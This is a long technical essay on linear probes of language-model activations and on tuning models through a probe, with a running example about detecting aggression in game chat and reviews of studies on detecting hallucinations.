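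The weight-decay result also suggests that the training settings affect how much a concept comes to dominate. To raise a fixed probe's score by 2, tuning must move the activation a distance of 2/‖w‖ along the probe's weight vector w, which is 2 if w has length 1 and 20 if it has length 0.1. A fixed probe with small weights might therefore change the activations more for the same change in score. However, the simulated network started from random weights and had only two numbers to represent, whereas a language model starts with many useful distinctions that the adapters may disturb.

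For the same reason, a low reverse R² shouldn't count heavily against a single concept in a language model. In the earlier example, there are 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the class averages are 2.5 apart. A probe gets an AUC of 0.96, but the label explains only 0.2% of the total variance. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend comparing reverse R² with its ceiling, the share of variance in the strongest directions. For a single yes-or-no label, the ceiling is the share in the one strongest direction, which is 0.33% here, so the label reaches about 61% of its ceiling. If tuning makes the gap between class averages ten times as large, the label explains 17% of the total variance.

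Pretrained vision models fall between the two extremes. The researchers tested DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels, on drawn scenes whose contents they controlled. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals. In the same network with random weights, it explained 33%, or 66% with a better-chosen penalty. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained model's features (the reverse R²), compared with 2% in the random model's. On two standard benchmarks, however, probes did better on the pretrained model than on the random one, but the pretrained model's reverse R² was lower.

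Random features thus make the absolute score a poor guide, but researchers can still compare a model with an untrained copy. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, keeping its word vectors and randomizing the rest. Accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the number of bits needed to describe the labels grew from 192,000 to 294,000. The comparison was less clear when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, because one of their two methods gave a slightly better result for the random version of one layer.

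In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian evidence, the probability that a kind of probe gives to the labels before fitting, averaged over all its possible weights. A very flexible probe could produce many labellings, so it gives each one little probability. Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. Immer and colleagues conclude that when random representations match pretrained ones on accuracy, the probe has overfitted. They find this can happen even with linear probes.

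### Readable but not necessarily used

A probe may also read a concept that the model contains but doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's directions with a linear probe, removed them from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Conversely, Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction was a poor probe but changed the tuned model's behaviour considerably.

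Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one to add to the activations to change the output. Adding a direction more strongly usually has a larger effect on everything, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were. They report this in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

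For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, though an intermediate direction steered better than both. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the sentiment result largely to using different texts for probing and steering.

Poor steering along a probe direction doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept, because a good detector also has to cancel noise. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class means differed by 2 on both coordinates, but the discriminant gave the less variable coordinate 16 times the weight. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves an activation only 0.75 along the line between the class means. The rest of the push is in a direction where the class means don't differ. So steering along the probe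 direction could have a weak effect even if the model relies heavily on the difference between the classes.

Palit and colleagues instead removed parts of Gemma-2-2B's computation. They replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with sparse features that approximate it. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the choice of next token, and switched off one group at a time.

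| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those contributing only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those contributing to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features specific to the probe cut its score by more than half without changing the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token had the opposite effect, and changed the token in 92 to 100% of cases across the four concepts tested. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed even the probe's own score.

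This shows that a probe's score and the model's next token can depend on largely different computations. But some separation was likely, because the researchers had sorted the features by whether they contributed to the score, the next token, or both. The features that contributed to both had the largest effect on Gemma's scores, and removing them often changed the token too, so the concept is not entirely separate from the model's output. The test also covers only the next token. Recognizing an insult might leave that token unchanged and still affect the reply a sentence later, and Lee and colleagues found that removing a toxicity direction from GPT-2 made whole continuations less toxic.

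Even a careful removal experiment can fail to detect a concept that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when researchers disable one pathway, others may compensate and leave the behaviour unchanged. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the concept than a lack of change is evidence that it doesn't.

### What to report beside the pre-tuning score

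Before the games company claims that its model already represented aggression, it should compare its AUC of 0.86 with results that don't require any such representation.

| Comparison | What the company does | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the whole search many times with labels shuffled within each type of match | Luck in the search, a leak or a shortcut produced the score |
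| Untrained model | Fits the same probe to the same architecture with random weights | Pretraining added little that the probe needed |
| Words-only classifier | Trains a classifier on ready-made word vectors, without context | The probe mostly reads vocabulary |
| New source | Applies the probe, without refitting, to labelled chat from another game | If the AUC holds up, the direction isn't tied to one community's habits |
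| Causal test | Adds and removes the direction while the model continues a chat | If hostility changes as predicted, the model can use what the probe reads |

The search with shuffled labels has to include the choice of layer, tokens and penalty. For the untrained model, reporting description length as well as AUC would help. The company should also run a second version of the untrained model that keeps the trained word vectors, as Voita and Titov did, to see what the trained layers add to them.

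The words-only comparison may well be the hardest test. If that classifier reaches an AUC of 0.80, its separation d′ is about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the probe, so the model's use of context adds rather little. The company could then test the probe only on messages where vocabulary is a poor guide, such as friendly swearing and polite sarcasm.

A transfer test also needs a baseline. When Kutluozen and colleagues moved their probes between two drawing styles, the correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.4. The games company should compare the probe's AUC on the new game with the words-only classifier's, because a drop in both might only mean that the new game's messages are harder to classify.

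For the causal test, the company should try both the probe direction and the difference of means, and compare them with random directions that disturb neutral text just as much. Sadeghi and Becker made this kind of comparison when they steered three models towards declining to answer. On questions where the models had been wrong and unsure, the difference of means raised the share of refusals by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

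## Whether a close match before tuning determines what tuning changes

Even if the games company's pre-tuning probe passes all these comparisons, tuning may not strengthen the direction the probe found. A close match matters most at the start of training, because it determines which way training first pushes the activations and how hard. It has less influence on which cues the tuned model ends up using, and it may not reliably predict which layer is best to tune.

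### How the training signal reaches the weights

The earlier formula for the gradient, ∂L/∂h = (p − y)w, follows from the chain rule. Let z = w·h + b, so that p = σ(z). The logistic loss is −log p for an aggressive message (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) for a friendly one (y = 0). In both cases ∂L/∂z = p − y, and multiplying this by ∂z/∂h = w gives the formula.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation in proportion to (y − p)w. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.3 that a message is aggressive, an aggressive message gets a push of 0.7w and a friendly one gets −0.3w. Every push lies along the probe's current direction, and larger errors produce larger pushes.

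Training can't move an activation directly, however. It can only change weights in the layers below, and those weights affect every message. For a small step of size η, the change in message j's activation is

Δhⱼ = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) Kⱼᵢ w

The sum covers all the training messages. The matrix Kⱼᵢ, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a weight update for message i changes the activation of message j. If the model processes two insults similarly, an update for one will also change the other's activation. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) analyses tuning with the same three factors: the kernel, the direction and the error.

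The kernel can also make activations move in a direction other than w, even though the push is entirely along w. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the last layer before the probe computes them from two inputs as h₁ = u₁ and h₂ = u₁ + u₂. The probe reads only h₁, so w = (1, 0), and the adapters can change only u₁ and u₂. Training raises u₁ to raise h₁, which raises h₂ by the same amount. The activation therefore moves along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to w.

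### A well-fitted probe and a random one

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks hostility and the second tracks excitement. Aggressive messages average (1, 0) and friendly ones (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate within a class. The separation d′ along the first coordinate is 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92, and excitement doesn't distinguish the classes. For simplicity, the step size is 1, the kernel leaves pushes unchanged, and every message in a class moves by the push on the class average.

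| | Well-fitted probe, w = (2, 0) | Random probe, w = (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the average aggressive message | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Push on that message | (0.24, 0) | (−0.39, 0.52) |
| Gap between the class averages after one step | (2.48, 0) | (1.23, 1.03) |
| AUC along the first coordinate after one step | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Tuning with the well-fitted probe amplifies the existing direction. The random probe happens to point the wrong way on hostility, so tuning with it moves the classes closer together on the hostility coordinate. It also moves them apart on the excitement coordinate, which makes that coordinate a less reliable measure of excitement.

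If the company also trains the probe, the same step changes the probe's weights to about (0.69, 0.8), so later steps will increase the gap on hostility. But they will also keep increasing the gap on excitement, because the second weight is still 0.8.

The well-fitted probe's improvement depends on the assumption that the layers below can move each class as a block. They may be unable to. When an unpenalized logistic probe has fully converged on its training messages, its errors satisfy

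Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ = 0

When a probe is fitted without a penalty, the activations weighted by the probe's errors sum to zero, because otherwise a small change in w would reduce the loss. If the adapters can only apply a linear transformation to the activations the probe already reads, Kⱼᵢ equals hᵢ·hⱼ, so the pushes on every message add up to zero and tuning changes nothing. If the probe was fitted with a penalty, the weighted sum of activations is a multiple of w instead. Tuning then multiplies the part of each activation along w by the same factor, which leaves d′ unchanged.

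So tuning can improve on a fully fitted probe only by using information that a linear probe couldn't read at that layer. Any amplification then has to come with consolidation or construction. A close match influences where the extra information goes but doesn't supply it.

### Fitting the probe first and tuning afterwards

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a poor starting probe can damage useful features. In its simplest example, a model computes a single feature from two inputs, and a probe multiplies that feature by a number v. For the games company, the inputs could be the strength of insults, x₁, and of threats, x₂. The untuned feature is x₁ + x₂, which is exactly the aggression score the company wants, but the company's training messages contain insults and no threats.

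If the probe starts at v = 0, training raises both v and the feature's weight on insults, B₁, until their product is 1. With a squared-error loss and small steps, v² − B₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and B₁ ≈ 1.27. An insult of strength 1 then correctly scores 1. An equally strong threat scores only 0.79, because no training message contained a threat and the weight on threats is still 1. If the company fits the probe first, v is already 1 when tuning starts, so there is no error to correct and tuning doesn't change the feature.

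Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two-layer linear models. With perfect pretrained features, tuning from a random probe always produces errors on some unfamiliar inputs, no matter how early training stops, while tuning from a fitted probe produces none. The second result is a limiting case where tuning has nothing to improve, so it doesn't show that tuning would strengthen an imperfect direction.

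They also tested image classifiers on familiar images and on shifted images, which differed systematically from the training images. In one dataset, the model learned to recognize bears from black bears and sloth bears, then had to classify brown bears and polar bears. Average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the model from a random probe | 85.1% | 59.3% |
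| Fit a probe on the unchanged model | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fit the probe, then tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test images raised the accuracy of ordinary tuning only to 61.3%. In the dataset with the bears, tuning from a random probe moved the activations of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Fitting the probe first reduced these figures to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which fits the theory well. The difference between familiar and shifted images is in the predicted direction but small, so tuning changes the activations of unfamiliar inputs much more in real networks than in the linear model.

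Training a probe before tuning did not always give the best results. On familiar satellite images, ordinary tuning reached 56.5% and probing first reached only 51.8%, possibly because the pretrained features suited the task poorly. Ren and colleagues examine such cases by stopping the probe's training at different points. Activations change less during tuning when the initial error is smaller, so training the probe for longer usually reduces how much tuning changes them.

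The paper describes three outcomes, depending on how well the probe fits the training examples before tuning. If the fit is almost perfect, tuning barely moves the activations. If the fit is moderately good, the activations become longer but keep roughly the same direction. If the probe is almost untrained, the activations first move in inconsistent directions and may end up quite different from how they started.

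The middle outcome may not be amplification, because activations can grow longer without separating further. There is better evidence that the original structure survives tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned seven copies of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, starting each from a probe trained for a different length of time. They combined every tuned network with every tuned probe. Networks that started from nearly untrained probes worked poorly with probes from the other copies, while those that started from better-fitted probes were largely interchangeable.

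The best amount of probe training depends on how useful the untuned features are. Ren and colleagues tested this by training two image models to identify flowers. The first had learned from the large ImageNet dataset without labels, and a probe on its activations fitted 60% of the training images. Its test accuracy after tuning was 77.0% when tuning started from an untrained probe, 84.9% from a probe trained for 200 passes through the data, and 86.8% from one stopped at the best point in between. The second model had learned to classify small pictures from CIFAR-10, and its probe fitted only 7% of the training images. Its accuracy after tuning was 60.7% from an untrained probe, 44.0% from the 200-pass probe, and 63.7% from the best stopping point. Starting from the best available direction can evidently lower accuracy if that direction is a poor match.

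The games company is probably closer to the first case. If the classes are equally common, the scores are bell-shaped and the probabilities are accurate, a probe with an AUC of 0.86 has an average error of about 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a probe that gives every message a probability of 0.5. At an AUC of 0.96, the average error would still be about 0.15. Fitting the probe first therefore reduces the initial pushes but doesn't remove them.

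### Why the length of the probe matters too

Two probes can point in the same direction and still tune a model differently. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, show why by separating the change in a message's score into two parts:

Δzⱼ = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) [(hᵢ·hⱼ + 1) + w·(Kⱼᵢw)]

The first term in the square brackets comes from changes to the probe, and the second from changes to the activations. For a given error, doubling the length of the probe w doubles the push on the activations but quadruples the second term, so with a longer probe the activations move less for the same change in score.

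Fitting a probe makes it much longer, as Tomihari and Sato measured in RoBERTa-base, a language model used mainly for classification. On RTE, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled for whether one follows from the other, the probe's length grew from 0.78 to 31. LoRA tuning moved the activations by 10.6 when it started from an untrained probe and by 4.63 when it started from the fitted one. In a separate test on film reviews, multiplying the starting probe by a larger constant almost always made the activations move less.

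Length also affects how much of the early learning happens inside the model. On CB, another sentence-pair task, changes to the activations accounted for only 0.04% of the initial change in scores when LoRA started from an untrained probe, but nearly all of it when the probe was fitted first. Fitting the probe first therefore makes early improvements depend mostly on changes inside the model, which is the aim of probe-tuning, even though the activations may move less overall.

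However, smaller movement is not evidence of amplification. Tomihari and Sato report Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares variation between classes with variation within them and is therefore related to d′. On RTE, the ratio was 86 in the untuned model, 2,970 after LoRA tuning that started from an untrained probe, and 21 after LoRA tuning that started from a fitted one. But on CB, tuning from a fitted probe raised it from about 81,000 to 2.1 million. Ratios this large can't reflect how well a probe would separate new texts, and they don't measure separation along the original direction. Still, the drop on RTE shows that tuning can preserve features without making the classes more distinct.

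Long probes can also be overconfident. On RTE, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 18 percentage points when LoRA started from a fitted probe and 12 when it didn't. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced both gaps to about 6 points. The games company would need this correction if it flags messages above a fixed probability, though the correction wouldn't change its AUC.

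In both these experiments and those of Kumar and colleagues, the probe is on the final layer, and the analyses assume small steps or simplified networks. The derivation also applies to a probe at layer 14, but the results of a longer tuning run could differ considerably from what it predicts.

### Whether easy features win

A direction can match the annotations closely because it mixes the intended concept with a shortcut. Tuning may then strengthen whichever is easier to use. For example, tuned versions of BERT often predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

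In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether ease of extraction explains such choices. They measured ease by description length, which is shorter for features a classifier learns quickly. In each dataset, a target feature determined the correct label, and a shortcut feature usually appeared with the target. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut appeared without the target, from none to half. Only these examples show that the shortcut is unreliable.

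The first experiment used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's description length was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

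Lovering and colleagues repeated the test on 20 sets of artificial English sentences with T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a simpler network. The models had to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but could use shortcuts such as sentence length or an opening word like "often". The correlations between use of the target feature and its relative ease of extraction were statistically significant. The researchers calculated description length by training all of each classifier's weights, so their measure reflects how easily a model learns a feature during tuning, which a probe's AUC on unchanged activations only roughly approximates.

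Tuning by reinforcement learning seems to be biased in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively when the prompt had a target feature and negatively when it didn't. Another language model scored the sentiment and supplied the reward. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

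When no training example separated the two features, reward on prompts containing only one of them was higher when the target was relatively easy to extract, and this correlation was again statistically significant. Harder targets also required more counterexamples. One task needed them in 1% of the training prompts, the rating task in 5%, and a task based on counting spaces in 50%. In the space-counting task, the model also began to fail on prompts that contained both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negatively regardless of the prompt. The researchers excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe mostly successful training.

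For the games company, the target might be hostility towards another player and the shortcut a swearword. If only 20 of its 5,000 messages are friendly but contain swearing, tuning may favour swearing even though the untuned model represents hostility well. Adding several hundred such messages would probably steer tuning towards hostility more than finding a layer with a slightly higher AUC. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supports the distinction between representing a feature and favouring it. RoBERTa learned to represent useful linguistic features early in pretraining, but needed far more data before it preferred them to superficial ones.

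Researchers have also used probes to predict a model's performance after tuning, without examining which features the tuned model uses. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, fitted probes for seven linguistic properties, such as tense and word order, at each of 12 layers in 25 models. They used the probes' accuracies to predict each model's performance after tuning on six language tasks. Predictions from the three most useful accuracies had 42 to 81% less error than predictions from random numbers, depending on the task.

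This evidence is weaker than it seems. Each model had 84 accuracies, which allow more than 95,000 combinations of three, so choosing the best combination probably inflated the result. Twenty of the 25 models were versions that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text. A badly damaged model tends to do poorly both on probes and after tuning, even if neither result has much to do with any particular feature. The layers that best predicted tuning performance were also often not those where probes were most accurate, which counts somewhat against using the highest pre-tuning AUC to predict which layer will benefit most.

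A feature can become easier to extract even as a model relies on it less. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied the word-overlap shortcut in BERT, comparing ordinary tuning with methods that give less weight to training examples a shortcut can solve. To measure how easily a linear probe could detect overlap, they divided the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the number needed with one. This ratio was 1.9 in the pretrained model, 3.2 after ordinary tuning and up to 4.9 after tuning against the shortcut.

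Yet the models tuned against the shortcut handled misleading overlap better. In one version, accuracy on pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 39% to 75%, while the ratio rose from 3.2 to 4.8. A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. A stronger representation of a feature may therefore accompany less reliance on it. This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured ease before tuning. In the games company's model, a clearer direction for swearing after tuning could mean the model has learned to make exceptions for friendly swearing.

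### Where a fact appears and where to edit it

The strongest evidence against assuming that a concept is best tuned at the layer where the model represents it best comes from attempts to change individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly, such as the country where a university is located.

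They first located each fact by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject and so makes the correct answer less likely. It then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those activations contain information about the fact. They then used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a specified false answer.

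Edits did not tend to work better at layers where restoring activations had a larger effect, as they should have if location mattered. The correlation between editing success and this effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the effect of restoring activations raised this to 94.8%.

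The 94.7% should be read with care, because most of the variation probably comes from ROME working badly at the last layer. Its average success was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little difference for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The goal closest to amplification was to make the model more confident in a fact it already knew. Even for that goal, knowing where the fact appeared hardly helped in choosing a layer. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

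This result carries over only partly to probe-tuning. An edit can succeed at many layers because it only has to change the final answer, and later layers can override earlier ones. In probe-tuning, the improvement has to appear at the layer the probe reads. Causal tracing also differs from a pre-tuning probe because it measures an activation's effect on the output. The experiments covered single facts in short English prompts, and a concept such as aggression may behave differently.

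The result is more relevant to where the adapters go. A probe may detect aggression best at layer 14 even if the most effective changes are at layer 5, which could then pass on more information about irony or who is speaking. Successful tuning at layer 14 also wouldn't show that the model originally computed aggression there. A layer with a lower AUC before tuning might have reached the same AUC afterward.

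The games company can test the choice of probe layer separately from the choice of adapter layers. It could keep the adapters in layers 1 to 8, tune through probes at layers 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20, and check whether the layers with the best AUC before tuning also have the best AUC afterwards. It could then keep the probe at layer 14 and move the same number of adapters between early and late layers below it. Several runs at each setting would help distinguish real differences from chance, but five layers and one concept are too few to establish a general rule. To find one, the company would have to repeat the comparison with other concepts, such as cheating accusations or requests for personal information.

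## What happened when models were tuned through a probe

At least two groups have tuned language models through a probe and compared the result with a probe on the unchanged model. Both wanted to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported details that a model presents as fact. Tuning improved detection in almost every test, but the gain varied a lot, and neither study was designed to find out what caused it.

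### Fabricated names and dates

Obeso and colleagues had five chat models write long answers to factual questions about subjects such as medical research, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, and they instructed Claude to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims. The labels therefore partly measure how hard a detail is to verify, and a probe could raise its AUC by recognizing obscure details, whether or not they are false.

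The human annotator who agreed with Claude in 84% of cases checked only 50 items, so the true rate of agreement could be from about 71% to 92%. In a larger check, the researchers had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details. If 16% of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would reach an AUC of only about 0.84. The tuned probes scored higher, so either Claude makes fewer mistakes than that or its mistakes follow a pattern that probes can learn. Any such pattern is probably not peculiar to Claude 4 Sonnet, because AUCs rose by about 0.01 when Claude Opus 4 labelled 224 test answers instead, though the two Claude models may well make the same kinds of mistakes.

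The probe is linear and reads the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the tuned version, the researchers put LoRA adapters in all the layers below the probe and trained the adapters and the probe together, so the probe's direction can change during tuning.

A label covers a whole item, although often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may lie entirely in the last two digits. Obeso and colleagues deal with this by combining two losses:

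(1 − ω) × Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

ℓ is the logistic loss, pᵢ is the probe's probability for token i, and yᵢ is that token's label. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight cᵢ of 10 for tokens inside a labelled item and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers the items s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. ω rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose the three tokens of a fabricated date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token loss is 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02, so training pushes hard to raise the two low scores. The loss that uses only the highest-scoring token is 0.11, because one confident token is enough to flag the date. For a supported date, this loss is low only if every token scores low. It could also train the adapters to gather evidence from the whole item into one token, which would be consolidation.

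The "before" AUC in this table comes from a linear probe trained with the same loss on the unchanged model. The gains in separation d′ are calculated from the AUCs, assuming bell-shaped score distributions of equal width.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Gain in d′ | Llama-3.3-70B, before and after | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854, 0.894 | 0.28 | 0.867, 0.905 | 0.28 |
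| Medical answers | 0.856, 0.896 | 0.28 | 0.873, 0.906 | 0.25 |
| Trivia | 0.918, 0.965 | 0.60 | 0.948, 0.983 | 0.68 |
| Maths | 0.845, 0.885 | 0.26 | 0.864, 0.875 | 0.07 |

On long factual answers, the smaller model's d′ rises from about 1.49 to 1.76. These figures are rough because each item's score is its highest token score, which is unlikely to follow a bell curve. They are also sensitive to label errors. If 8% of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, the true AUCs would be about 0.92 and 0.97, and d′ would have risen from 2.0 to 2.6. More importantly, the two values come from different probes, so the gain does not measure how far the classes moved apart along the original direction.

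The medical questions and the maths problems were not in the training data. The smaller model gained about as much on them as on the kind of question it was trained on, so the adapters can't have simply memorized which details Claude had rejected. The larger model gained almost nothing on maths. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of correct solutions, the share of wrong solutions it caught fell from 69% to 65% after tuning.

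Tuning produced similar gains with fewer labels. The two Llama models learned from about 25,000 annotated answers, while Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B each had 2,000 of their own. Tuning raised the latter three models' AUCs on long answers by 0.04 to 0.06. This fits the idea that the labels mostly select information the model already has, although 2,000 long answers contain many more than 2,000 labelled details.

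The tuned probes also worked on text that other models had written, with AUCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe that mainly detected a model's awareness of making something up should have done much worse, because the model hadn't made up the text it was reading. The tuned models seem largely to assess whether a detail is plausible, using their own knowledge. The score is therefore useful for detection, but weaker evidence about what a model was doing when it wrote the answer.

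### The cost to the model's own writing

Tuning through the probe made Llama-3.1-8B a worse chatbot unless the researchers penalized changes to its output. They measured those changes with KL divergence, which compares the tuned model's probabilities for the next token with the original's and is 0 when the probabilities are identical. They also had GPT-4.1 choose between the tuned and original models' answers, and gave both models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

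| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | AUC | KL divergence | Share of comparisons won | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.854 | 0 | 50% | 70.9% |
| Tuned, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Tuned, weak KL penalty | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| Tuned, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The strong penalty, which gives the KL divergence and the probe's loss equal weight, preserved about 90% of the gain in AUC and left the output almost unchanged. But the paper's main results come from models tuned with a weak penalty based on predicting the next word, which did little to protect the output. GPT-4.1 preferred the tuned model's answers in only 34% of comparisons.

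It's not surprising that the penalty lowers the probe's score so little. The activation at layer 30 has 4,096 coordinates, so the adapters have plenty of room to make fabricated details stand out along a direction that has little effect on the last two layers. But most of the gain then has little to do with how the model predicts the next word. The adapters could have built a classifier beside the model's ordinary computation, or they could have strengthened information that the model already had but seldom used.

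Obeso and colleagues saw some models become more cautious when tuned with a weak penalty, but only when the probe was on the final layer. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, still gave the wrong name for a referee but added that it could not confirm the answer. The researchers present these cases as anecdotes.

### Answers that go beyond the source

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, tuned models to detect a different kind of hallucination. The models answered questions from supplied passages, and any claim the passages didn't support counted as a hallucination. The questions were about facts that Wikipedia cited to sources from after 23 May 2024, so that the models could not have learned them in pretraining. The passages contained the answer to about half of the 4,623 questions. For the rest, they only covered similar subjects, and the model was supposed to decline to answer.

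Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the unsupported tokens in each response. One person checked 100 responses and found close agreement, with an F1 of 95.4%. The researchers call this check preliminary, and it covered only whether each response contained a hallucination. It therefore gives little evidence about whether Gemini marked the right tokens, and the training uses those token labels.

The probe is a three-layer network attached to the middle layer. It trains together with LoRA adapters on an equally weighted sum of two losses, one for detecting unsupported tokens and one for predicting the next token. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the AUC at the middle layer from 0.789 to 0.896. By the same conversion as before, d′ rose from about 1.14 to 1.78, a gain more than twice as large as the one on long factual answers in Obeso and colleagues' study.

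Ridder and colleagues also tuned models on reference answers alone, without the detection loss. This didn't improve the AUC, which fell to 0.737 in Llama-3.1-8B, so adapting a model to the material isn't enough to make hallucinations easier to detect. But the comparison doesn't show whether the training signal needs to pass through a probe, because the models tuned on reference answers never received the token labels. They also learned from different text, since the joint training applies both losses to the annotated responses. A fairer test would train a model to write out which parts of a response are unsupported.

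Joint training also reduced the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that contained hallucinations from 57% to 13%, compared with 44% after training on reference answers alone. The largest improvement was on questions the passages didn't answer, where the rate fell from 71% to 11%, mainly because the model learned to decline. It declined 23% of all questions before tuning and 45% afterwards, close to the ideal of 50%. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, started with a much lower hallucination rate, which fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

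Ridder and colleagues credit the fall in hallucinations entirely to the better separation at the middle layer. This doesn't follow, because the next-token loss also trained the model to imitate the annotated responses, some of which declined to answer. To isolate the effect of the detection loss, the researchers would need to train on the same responses without it. It would also help to remove the new separation from the tuned model's activations and see whether the hallucinations return.

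Their tests of different layers are more informative. In the unchanged Llama-2-7B, linear probes separated hallucinated tokens best at intermediate layers, so the middle layer was a reasonable place to measure the "before" figure. In tuned models, however, a probe at the final layer could do better. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to detect hallucinations, the AUC was 0.931 with the probe in the middle and 0.937 with it at the end. In the much smaller Gemma-3-270M, the figures were 0.815 and 0.835. A probe at the end has about twice as many adapted layers below it, so its advantage may come from the adapters' greater capacity. But the researchers don't report probe results at each layer for the unchanged versions of these two models, so the final layer may already have been better before tuning.

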